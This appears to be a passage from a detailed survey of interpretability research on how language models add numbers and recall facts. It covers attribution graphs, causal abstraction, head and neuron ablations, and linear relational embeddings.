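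The effect of such a feature depends on what the model has to compute next. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. They also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27, which is the model's answer. The addition is the same as in a plain sum, but the steps after it are different. Similarly, Llama adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 into February.

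Haiku's explanation of its method doesn't match the graph. When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the plain sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to calculate them by a different process. The explanation is therefore poor evidence of a carrying step, although the graph is too incomplete to rule one out.

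### From one sum to others

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, at least directly, how it computes x + y. A model uses different mechanisms for different sums only if some sums depend on a path that others don't. The size path and the last-digit path are both active on the same sum, 36 + 59, so their existence doesn't mean that the model meets this condition.

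The best evidence that the two paths are general comes from the connection weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connections among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections make sense given the operand plots. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8. This looks like one table with many entries, each of which matters for only a few sums, though the model seems to use them all in the same way. The analysis leaves out connections that pass through attention heads and covers only sums of numbers below 100.

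Comparing the graphs of two sums directly could be misleading, because the sums could share a mechanism but few features. A large transcoder tends to split one general feature into many specific ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

The method has other limits that matter here:

- It takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one number and not another. If the operator or the size of an operand changed where the heads attend, the graph would leave that step out.
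- Error nodes sometimes hide the important steps.
- Changes made in the replacement model predict the effects in the real model fairly well one layer later, but much less well after many layers.
- Labels can be wrong. From examples in ordinary text, the researchers first took a feature for 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5, and only the operand plots showed the mistake.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these. Addition may be unusually easy to explain with such graphs.

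Several groups have since applied the method to open models. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire returned to GPT-2's greater-than task with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to the five-organisation review, one feature is active only when the start year is close to 11, and it suppresses smaller numbers and promotes larger ones. Others promote large numbers whatever the start year is, and one promotes even answers after an odd year, which doesn't help with this task. The narrow features may reflect a separate rule for each range of years, or they may reflect the transcoder's training, which favours such features, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' study. For addition, the digit neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct allow a comparison without a transcoder.

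### Matching sums to candidate algorithms

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) asked whether one description fits every sum. They trained GPT-2 small further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, which gives 1,000 possible sums X + Y + Z. They wrote seven descriptions of what the model might have computed by a given layer. In three, the layer holds one of the numbers separately. In three others, it holds the sum of two of them (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z). In the last, it holds the total, but this description is trivial because it leaves out how the model reached that total.

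They tested each description by swapping the quantity it mentions between two sums. To test X + Y, they searched for up to 256 directions in the model's internal state that might carry this quantity. They then ran the model on one sum, such as 4 + 2 + 8, and replaced the values along these directions with those from another sum, such as 3 + 6 + 7. If the directions carry X + Y, the model should answer (3 + 6) + 8 = 17. The description's accuracy is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer.

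Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately, but by layer 11 they could swap only the total. Between those layers, every description except the trivial one was partly right, and X + Y was the most accurate of the three pairs. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

An accuracy of, say, 70% could mean that a description is slightly wrong on every sum, or right on some sums and wrong on others. To pursue the second possibility, the researchers divided up the sums at layer 7:

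1. For each description, they recorded whether the swap worked between every two sums, in both directions, one or neither.
2. Starting with the sums that passed most often, they built the largest group they could while keeping the average accuracy above a threshold.
3. The description with the largest group kept those sums, and the procedure started again with the rest.
4. Any sums left at the end went to the trivial description.

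Coverage is the share of sums that get a non-trivial description. A lower threshold raises coverage but allows more failed swaps. The researchers used thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At 90% and above, combinations of descriptions covered more of the 1,000 sums than single descriptions did, and the combination of all of them generally covered the most. At 80% this advantage disappeared. The researchers found a similar pattern on 64 logical expressions. When they required perfect accuracy, one combination covered 75% of the expressions, while the separate descriptions each covered at most half.

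Earlier, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap works. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failure counts against the description. Their thresholds are more practical, but the resulting groups need careful interpretation.

The descriptions can be read as stages of one calculation as well as rival algorithms. Layer 7 may hold X + Y for some sums and the separate numbers for others only because the model finishes the first addition earlier on some sums. One could check this by following each sum through the layers. If every sum goes from separate numbers to X + Y and then to the total, the model has one algorithm that runs at different speeds. If some sums reliably went through Y + Z instead, that would be much stronger evidence of different algorithms.

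Some groups could also pass the test even though the description is wrong. Suppose the layer holds only the total, and Z is 7 in every sum of a group. Swapping from 3 + 6 + 7 into 4 + 2 + 7 gives 16, as the X + Y description also predicts. Each value of Z appears in 100 of the 1,000 sums, so this could matter unless the groups contain varied numbers. The procedure also measures accuracy on the same swaps it used to choose the groups, which makes the figures somewhat too high.

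Knowing what the sums in each group have in common would help most. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their idea with an invented model whose order of addition depends on whether X is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or above 6. If the groups in a real model had boundaries like these, researchers could predict how that model handles a new sum. Otherwise the result is closer to a list of sums on which a description happened to work.

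### Sums that need a carry

If some sums need a step that others don't, that step is probably the carry. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied small models trained to add numbers digit by digit. They explain that any correct method must add each pair of digits, work out which pairs produce a carry, and add each carry to the next column. It must also pass a carry through any column whose digits add up to 9.

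The hard part of addition is passing a carry through several columns. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units add up to 13 and the other two columns each add up to 9, so the carry from the units passes through both. The model has to compute this before it writes the first digit. According to *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), a method that checks each column separately can handle 045 + 046 but fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns. The paper describes an algorithm that sorts the columns into three kinds: those that certainly produce a carry (6 + 7), those that certainly don't (2 + 3) and those that might (5 + 4). It then combines these results to determine every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign.

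A model that follows this algorithm uses one mechanism for all sums. It sorts the columns of 231 + 347 too, and finds that none produces a carry. Different neurons may be active when there is a carry, but the steps are the same.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that small two-layer models separate the steps of addition more clearly. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which positions need a carried 1, and neurons that Kruthoff identified in the MLP block add it. A circuit found only on sums without carries might well omit these neurons, so it could fail on sums with carries even if a circuit found on sums with carries worked on both.

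Kruthoff reports only suggestive evidence that three language models with 7 billion parameters use the same method. Neither the graph for Haiku nor the errors of GPT-J show a clear carrying step. The small models' training also strongly favored learning a carrying step, since it covered only arithmetic and the models had to process digits separately.

Swapping the carry between two sums would be a good way to test whether a large model represents it separately. Suppose we run 36 + 59 and replace the values along the directions thought to represent the carried 1 with those from 11 + 12, which has no carry. If the model represents the carry separately, it should answer 85 instead of 95. If the directions represent the size of the sum, the answer should move towards 25, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 23.

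### Longer numbers

It is less clear whether the mechanism changes with the length of the numbers. Longer sums are harder because a carry may have to pass through more columns while the model has the same number of layers. Gemma and Mistral seem to look only one digit ahead, so they should fail on some longer sums even if they use the same method for all lengths. A drop in accuracy at a certain length therefore doesn't show that a model has switched methods.

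Haiku's method for 36 + 59 does give a reason to expect some change for three-digit sums, though. For 436 + 259 = 695, a size estimate and a last digit are still enough, but only if the estimate is within 5 of the answer, which is a much smaller error relative to the size of the sum. Alternatively, the model could work out the last two digits exactly and estimate the size to within 50. A lookup table for all pairs of two-digit endings would need up to 10,000 entries instead of 100, so the model would probably need another way to get the tens digit. Comparing the graphs for these two sums, and suppressing the features for 6 and 9 in both, could show whether it has another way.

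## Intervening on heads and neurons during fact recall

Unlike the answer to a sum, "trumpet" can't be worked out from the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The model must have learned the fact in training, and must find it among everything else it associates with Miles Davis. The mechanism could differ between relations, such as the instrument he plays and the city he was born in. It could also differ between subjects, since a model may have learned a lot about Miles Davis and almost nothing about a minor trumpeter. And a model can get the answer right without having learned the fact, by guessing a common instrument.

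### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Most later studies start from the outline in Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model completes correctly. Applied to Miles Davis, their account has three stages:

1. At the position of "Davis", MLP blocks in the early layers add many things the model associates with Miles Davis, perhaps "jazz", "album" and "trumpet". The relation comes later in the sentence, so the model can't yet use it to choose between them.
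2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract "trumpet" from the enriched state at "Davis".

To find out when information moves to the last position, the researchers stopped that position from attending to certain words, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45%.

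They examined enrichment with the logit lens. For each subject, they collected words from Wikipedia passages about it and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the end of the subject's name were among those words. The share rose to almost half in the upper layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

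For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block ranked the final answer first in its output to the last position. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent there. For the other 32%, the model may have used another method, or several blocks may each have supported the answer without ranking it first.

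### Later changes to the outline

Later evidence supports the order of the stages. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that in four model architectures, the relation begins to control the output at the last position earlier than the subject does. It found the same order for facts and for tasks such as forming plurals.

The account of enrichment has changed more. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes redundancy among the layers that process the subject, so there may be no single layer that retrieves a fact. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs have a key role in GPT-type models, but models based on Alibaba's Qwen depend more on attention.

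### Four sources of partial support

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the extraction stage more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts that covered ten relations. In their account, several parts of the model each give some support to the right answer, and the model depends on the total.

Their method uses the fact that a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to. If we ignore the final rescaling step, then for "trumpet":

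head's contribution to the logit = Σ over positions (attention weight × score for "trumpet" in what the head reads there)

The terms for "Miles Davis" sum to the support from the subject's position, and the terms for "plays the" sum to the support from the relation's position. The researchers averaged both sums over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a *subject head* if it got more than ten times as much support from the subject's position as from the relation's, a *relation head* if the ratio was more than ten the other way, and a *mixed head* otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

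Subject heads promote facts about the subject, including irrelevant ones. Relation heads promote many answers of the right kind, such as a range of sports for a question about which sport a player plays, largely regardless of who the player is. Mixed heads do both. The MLP blocks at the last position also promote answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

Here is an invented example of how these sources could produce "trumpet":

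| Source | trumpet | jazz | piano | guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLP blocks | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total logit | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Each source scores a wrong answer highest, but "trumpet" has the highest total and is about seven times as probable as "jazz" or "piano". Real heads fit this pattern less closely, and some score the right answer highest on their own. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one mixed head in layer 22 contributes 0.40 to "basketball" from the subject's position. From the relation's position, it contributes 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". Its total is 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games".

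Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These figures exclude several components that suppress the answer.

### How the balance differs between relations

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each source's direct contribution to the logits and measured the increase in loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the right answer. They report these increases for eight relations:

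| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| plays in the league called the | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| is from the country of | 197% | 235% | 101% | 256% |
| has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| is a professor at the university of | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
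| is a product by the company of | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

The percentages are relative to different starting losses, so comparing them within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. Even so, the relative importance of the head types clearly varies between kinds of fact. Relation heads matter most for the country a landmark is in and least for the main nutrient in a food. The balance also varies between facts with the same type of answer. Mixed heads matter much more than subject heads for the country of a landmark, but much less for the country of a person.

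Some of this variation comes from the classification. Subject heads seem almost irrelevant to sports partly because seven of the ten most important heads for that relation are classified as mixed, and mixed heads also attend to the subject. A head whose ratio drops from 11 to 9 changes category even though its behavior is nearly the same. The datasets are also very small, with six subjects for the league relation.

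### Does the relation select a fact or add to it?

Geva and colleagues liken the state at the last position to a query that extracts the requested attribute. If the model only adds together contributions from separate sources, no part of it needs to select that attribute. Subject heads would supply "basketball" for Michael Jordan whatever the question, and other parts would raise the scores of countries when the prompt asks for a country.

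Chughtai and colleagues found many signs of addition. Some subject heads promote "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the top three tokens are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". A sum would rank tokens this way, with another country and another fact about the Colosseum just below the right answer. They found only a handful of heads that attended more to the subject when the relation matched the facts those heads supply, and all of these involved countries.

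But more recent work gives selection a larger role. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on the year. In all four models tested, changing the relation affected which heads attended to the subject more than changing the year did. The heads most sensitive to the relation also supported the correct answer. The paper describes a second, direct route through the upper MLP blocks and reports that the balance between the two routes varies with the relation.

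Patching could distinguish between the two accounts. One could take the outputs of the subject heads on "Michael Jordan is from the country of" and insert them into the run on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Support for "basketball" should barely change if these heads supply the same facts regardless of the question, and should fall if the relation controls which facts they retrieve.

The sources are also harder to separate in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attends only to the relation's words but promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. The model had evidently moved information about the player to those words first, so the position a head reads from doesn't reliably show where its information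 originated.

### Neurons that respond to a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation whatever the subject. They used two models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and twelve relations. To select the neurons for a relation, such as a company's chief executive, they proceeded as follows:

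1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and four times as many prompts about other relations.
2. Average each neuron's output over all the tokens in a prompt.
3. Sort the prompts by this average, and score the neuron by how consistently the prompts about chief executives come first. The score, called average precision, is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0.2 for a neuron that has nothing to do with the relation.
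4. Keep the 3,000 neurons with the highest scores.

Liu and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting every output of three matrices in the MLP block. These outputs include the two values that a Llama neuron, in the usual sense, multiplies together, and each coordinate of the block's final output. By this count, the smaller model has 835,584 neurons, and 3,000 is about 0.4% of them. Setting one of the final coordinates to zero removes part of what every neuron in the usual sense contributes to the block's output, so this ablation is less precise than it sounds.

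The researchers then set the selected neurons to zero and tested each relation on 50 facts about subjects that had not been used to select them. Accuracy fell markedly for most relations, while ablating 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the subjects were new, the neurons must be involved in the relation itself, but they might only recognise words such as "CEO". Ablating them also reduced accuracy in nearly all cases when the researchers translated the questions into five other languages, which is evidence against that explanation. The neurons may still help the model process the question more than retrieve the answer.

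### Effects on other relations

If each relation had its own mechanism, ablating the neurons for one should leave the others intact. This was roughly true on average up to a threshold of 3,000 to 10,000 neurons, with many exceptions. Ablating the neurons for an athlete's sport badly damaged answers about playing position, but not the reverse. This makes sense if the model has to identify the sport before it can name a position. Ablating the neurons for "father" also reduced accuracy on "mother". The two sets share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though these relations also share many subjects.

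Some ablations improved accuracy on other relations. For example, removing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved both models' accuracy on company headquarters. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country made the smaller model better at naming the landmark's continent but made the larger model worse. Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the two models, which makes it hard to infer from the overlaps which relations are related.

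### Why some facts survive

The ablation doesn't affect all the facts of a relation equally. Removing 3,000 neurons reduced accuracy to zero for only one relation, a landmark's country, and only in the larger model. Some relations are also more sensitive to ablation than others. In the smaller model, removing just 50 neurons reduced accuracy on a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, but the model still named about 20% of people's occupations correctly after 50,000 were removed.

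Another of the experiments suggests that different facts do not depend on different neurons. Liu and colleagues took the prompts that the smaller model still answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. They restored the top 1,000 and removed only the other 2,000. Across the twelve relations, the model still got 25 of the 103 prompts wrong. It could recall the other 78 facts without either group of neurons, but not without both.

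This is expected if both groups add support to the same answer, and the answer fails only when its total support drops below a competitor's. A fact with a larger margin would survive more damage even if the model recalled every fact in the same way. Playing positions are an exception, since removing the 2,000 neurons alone made 11 of the 20 answers fail.

Frequent facts may have larger margins. The researchers counted how often each fact's subject and object appear in the same document in Dolma, a large public text collection, because Llama 2's training text is not public. In most relations, the surviving facts were more frequent. The difference was significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11), so the evidence is suggestive at best.

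### Recall, surface cues and guesses

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built datasets to separate such cases in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. (Their "heuristics" are surface cues in the text, unlike the heuristic neurons in arithmetic.) The three groups of factual prompts were:

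| Group | Example from GPT-2 XL | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore | a well-known subject; a correct answer that is stable across paraphrases; no detected cue |
| Surface cue | Hirashima Hideyoshi has a citizenship of Japan | an invented subject; a stable answer; one detected cue |
| Guess | Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia | a little-known subject; an answer that appears for only one paraphrase |

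A cue can be the form of a name, an overlap between the subject and the answer, or a sentence that favours one answer regardless of the subject. The researchers tested for the last kind by replacing the subject's name with "He" or "She" and checking whether the model still considered the answer likely.

*Causal tracing* is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's initial vectors, which usually makes the answer less likely, and then restores one internal state at a time to measure how much of the lost probability returns. In tests with this method, the most important states for recall were those of the middle MLP blocks at the end of the subject's name. For guesses, late states at the last position mattered most, and for surface cues, no position stood out.

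The effects of blocking attention differed just as clearly between cases. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by about 80% for recall and 40% for guesses, but hardly at all for surface cues. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by about 50% for guesses and 20% for surface cues.

Averaging hid these differences. When Saynova and colleagues combined about 330 prompts from each group, the causal tracing result again peaked in the middle MLP blocks at the subject. A researcher who saw only this average would conclude that the model recalls facts from those blocks, although two thirds of the prompts did not produce this peak on their own.

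The same problem could affect earlier studies. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, of the kind Geva and colleagues used, and found 510 that might depend on a surface cue. The filters show only that a cue is present and would favour the answer. They don't rule out that the model also stores the fact.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Answers had to be correct only in the recall group. Russia is wrong for Sonar Kollektiv, which is from Berlin, and an invented person has no citizenship, so the study doesn't directly compare three ways of producing a correct answer. The main results also come from the completions with the highest probabilities in each group. The last position mattered more when the researchers used the completions with the lowest probabilities instead.

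The weak effect of blocking attention to the subject is also puzzling for cues based on names. If the model infers "Japan" from "Hirashima Hideyoshi", that information has to come from the name. Perhaps it had already reached other words in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues warn that blocking attention in a few layers can miss this transfer.

### Relations, subjects or weights

The parts of the model involved in recall differ between relations. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used activation patching and found that one group of heads was most important for recalling a book's language and a distinct group for recalling an animal's classification. Relations may also differ in how concentrated these parts are. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a relation's specificity, estimated from its range of possible answers, predicts how concentrated its features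 are in single heads.

But heads that supply languages and heads that supply animal classes can carry out the same step with different contents. The evidence that each relation uses a different sequence of steps is much weaker. All the relations Chughtai and colleagues tested seem to fit one scheme, in which the model adds support from the subject to support from the relation, with weights that depend on the relation. The possible exceptions are relations that require an intermediate fact. For example, recalling an athlete's playing position may require recalling the sport.

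Searching for heads on one relation at a time can also make them look more specialised than they are. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looked for heads through which a distracting fact in the prompt influences the answer. Ablating heads found on a single relation damaged ordinary recall more than ablating heads found on a mixture of relations. The paper suggests that the single-relation search also picks up heads the model normally uses to recall that relation.

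Within one relation, different subjects can depend on different neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B, MLP neurons that each respond to a particular subject. Multiplying one cell's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that subject but had almost no effect on recall for other subjects. For many subjects, activating the right cell at a placeholder word was enough for the model to recall facts about the subject. But each cell seems to have the same role for its own subject, so this too could be one lookup table.

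These cells also seem to conflict with the claim that Qwen models store facts mostly in attention. The two findings are compatible if an MLP neuron identifies the subject and attention heads supply much of the information about it.

The best evidence for different mechanisms is that a model can use either recall or surface cues within a single relation. When it completes a sentence about a famous person's citizenship, it retrieves something it learned about that person. It has learned nothing about an invented person, so it must use the name or the sentence. The two cases have different intermediate steps, and different interventions change the answer.

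Even this contrast could arise if the model always adds up the same kinds of contributions and only their sizes differ. If the model has stored no facts about a subject, stored facts contribute almost nothing to the sum, and the relation and the form of the name determine the answer. The same parts would operate on every prompt, so the model wouldn't have to switch methods.

Moderately well-known people could help distinguish the two possibilities. If the methods contribute to a common sum, the middle MLP blocks at the subject should become gradually more important as the subject becomes more familiar. If the model switches between methods, these blocks should have little effect below some threshold of familiarity and a strong effect above it. Saynova and colleagues selected clear examples of each group, so their datasets leave out many of the cases in between. Repeating the causal tracing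 for one relation, with subjects ranging from obscure to famous, would fill that gap.

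## Approximating fact recall with one linear map per relation

If a model recalls facts by adding up support from the subject and the relation, as Chughtai and colleagues suggest, the step from subject to answer may be fairly simple once the relation is fixed. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one matrix and one offset per relation can approximate this step. For example, the same matrix and offset should turn a model's state for Miles Davis into "trumpet" and its state for Cat Stevens into "guitar". This works well for some relations and hardly at all for others, so the researchers conclude that models may store and extract facts that look similar in very different ways.

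### Building the map from eight examples

The map's input is s, the running state at the last token of the subject's name. Hernandez and colleagues take s from a layer in the first half of the model, after the early layers have added facts about the subject. The map should produce o, the state at the last position after the final layer, from which the model decodes its answer. The model's computation from s to o is a function F, with o = F(s) as long as the rest of the prompt stays the same.

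F runs through many layers and is far from linear overall. But close to one particular subject s₁, a small change in s has a roughly proportional effect:

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

J₁ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in o changes with one number in s. Multiplying out the bracket leaves a matrix times s, plus a constant. The researchers computed the matrix and the constant for eight subjects with the same relation and averaged them:

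W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

LRE(s) = βWs + b

This is the *linear relational embedding* (LRE) of the relation. W underestimates how much o differs between subjects, by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for countries' capitals, and the number β corrects for this. The researchers used β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. They also put the other seven facts at the start of each prompt, so that the model would name an instrument rather than another word that can follow "plays the".

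This map isn't trained on correct answers, so it avoids a common worry with linear classifiers, that they learn the facts themselves. But it describes only how F behaves near eight subjects.

### LRE faithfulness and causality

*LRE faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which LRE(s) decodes to the full model's first answer token. It is unrelated to circuit faithfulness, which involves ablating parts of the model.

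*Causality* tests the map in reverse. Suppose we want the model to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, and o′ is the final state it produces for Cat Stevens. If the map is right, the necessary change to Miles Davis's state is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researchers add Δs to s, run the rest of the real model, and count a success if its top answer is now "guitar". Causality is the share of successes. They use an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W, because an exact inverse would mostly amplify noise.

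### Results for GPT-J

The dataset has 47 relations and over 10,000 facts. It covers factual knowledge, common sense (the colour of a fruit), word forms and social stereotypes (the gender associated with an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues scored each map only on facts that the model recalls correctly, and averaged the scores over 24 random choices of the eight examples.

They report that 48% of the relations have a map that recovers the answer for a majority of subjects. The cutoff seems to have been an LRE faithfulness of 0.60, which 22 of the 46 relations with detailed results reach. Another nine are between 0.50 and 0.60, including the instrument relation. A selection of the results for GPT-J shows how wide the range is:

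| Relation | Different answers | LRE faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| largest city of a country | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| sport of an athlete | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| instrument of a musician | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| currency of a country | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| constellation of a star | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
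| country of a landmark | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| mother of a person | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| chief executive of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The contrast is most striking for chief executives. GPT-J names 69 of them correctly (an appendix to the paper gives an average of about 90), but no linear method in the study exceeds 6%.

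The researchers also tried four simpler methods. They decoded s directly with the logit lens, added a fixed offset to s without using a matrix, trained a linear regression on the same eight examples, and built an LRE from the subject's initial vector. The LRE from the later state did best in all four categories of relation. Its advantage over the one from the initial vector suggests that the map depends on facts the early layers add, not only on the subject's name.

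The choice of layer also matters. For athletes' sports, the map works from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then fails abruptly, probably because in later layers the state at the end of "Lionel Messi" is increasingly used to predict the next word, "plays". When the researchers removed "plays the sport of" from the prompts, so that the sport came right after the athlete's name, the map kept improving in the later layers.

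### Edits that work where the fit is poor

Across relations, LRE faithfulness and causality correlate at 0.84. This is somewhat inflated because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two agree as closely as possible and chose the layers to maximise causality. When they chose the layers to maximise faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

Causality is nearly always the higher of the two. For currencies, the map gives the model's answer for only 58% of countries, but edits based on it succeed 98% of the time. One reason may be that the offset b cancels out of the formula for Δs. If W is good and b is poor, the map's answers will be wrong but the edits will still work. Editing is also easier than predicting the answer, because the edit only has to move s into a region where the real model, with its nonlinear later layers, gives the new answer.

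Even for chief executives, 31% of edits succeed. With hundreds of possible names, this is far above chance, so W contains something relevant to the relation even though the map almost never produces the right name.

### How a map can fail on a simple function

A poor fit doesn't have to mean that the model is doing anything complicated. Suppose the subject's state has only two numbers, s₁ and s₂, and the model multiplies them, so F = s₁ × s₂. The derivative with respect to s₁ is s₂, and the derivative with respect to s₂ is s₁. With two examples, the calculation is:

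| Example | F | J | Js | F − Js |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Average | | W = (0, 0) | | b = −1 |

The derivatives cancel, so the map gives −1 for every subject, although F is 1 at both of the examples used to build it. Changing β makes no difference because β multiplies zero. No linear map can match F at all four points, because it would need an offset of 1 to be right at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an offset of −1 to be right at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where F is −1.

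For F = s₁ + 2s₂, the derivatives are (1, 2) everywhere and the offset is 0, so the map is exact. Each function is a single short rule that covers every input. If a model used the sum for one relation and the product for another, the difference in fit would reflect a real difference in the computation. But a poor fit for one relation is no evidence that the model treats the subjects within that relation differently from one another.

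The method can also miss a linear pattern that exists. Let s be a single number, and let F be 1 when s is positive and −1 when it is negative. At s = 1 and s = −1, F is flat, so the derivatives are zero, W and b are both zero, and the map gives 0 for both subjects. Yet F = s holds exactly for both. A model that switches sharply between answers could easily behave like this, since small changes to s would have little effect on either side of the switch.

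### Number of answers, names and frequency

Hernandez and colleagues note that the relations a linear map approximates worst are mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that the model may have too many such names to encode linearly in a single layer. This makes some sense, because eight examples can include every sport in the dataset but only a tiny share of the chief executives. For a new company, the map has to produce a name that appeared in none of its examples.

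The number of answers can't fully explain the difference, though. The map from adjectives to comparatives is almost perfect even though the dataset has 57 different comparatives, while the map from stars to constellations is poor with only 31 constellations. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) likewise reports near-perfect linear fits for word forms, where each word has its own answer, and poor fits for many-to-many relations such as part and whole. A linear map with more dimensions than examples can usually fit any one-to-one list, so this comparison is informative only for words left out of the fit. Word forms may also be easy because the comparative often begins with the same token as the adjective, so the map mostly needs to copy that token.

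In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated a different explanation, based on how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training text. They used GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data and copies saved during training. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together and built LREs as Hernandez and colleagues did, but with a separate β for each relation.

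Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with appearances of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59). Relations had an average causality above 0.9 once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this was true whether the pairs reached that count early or late in training. Smaller models seem to need more exposure, although three models are too few to be sure.

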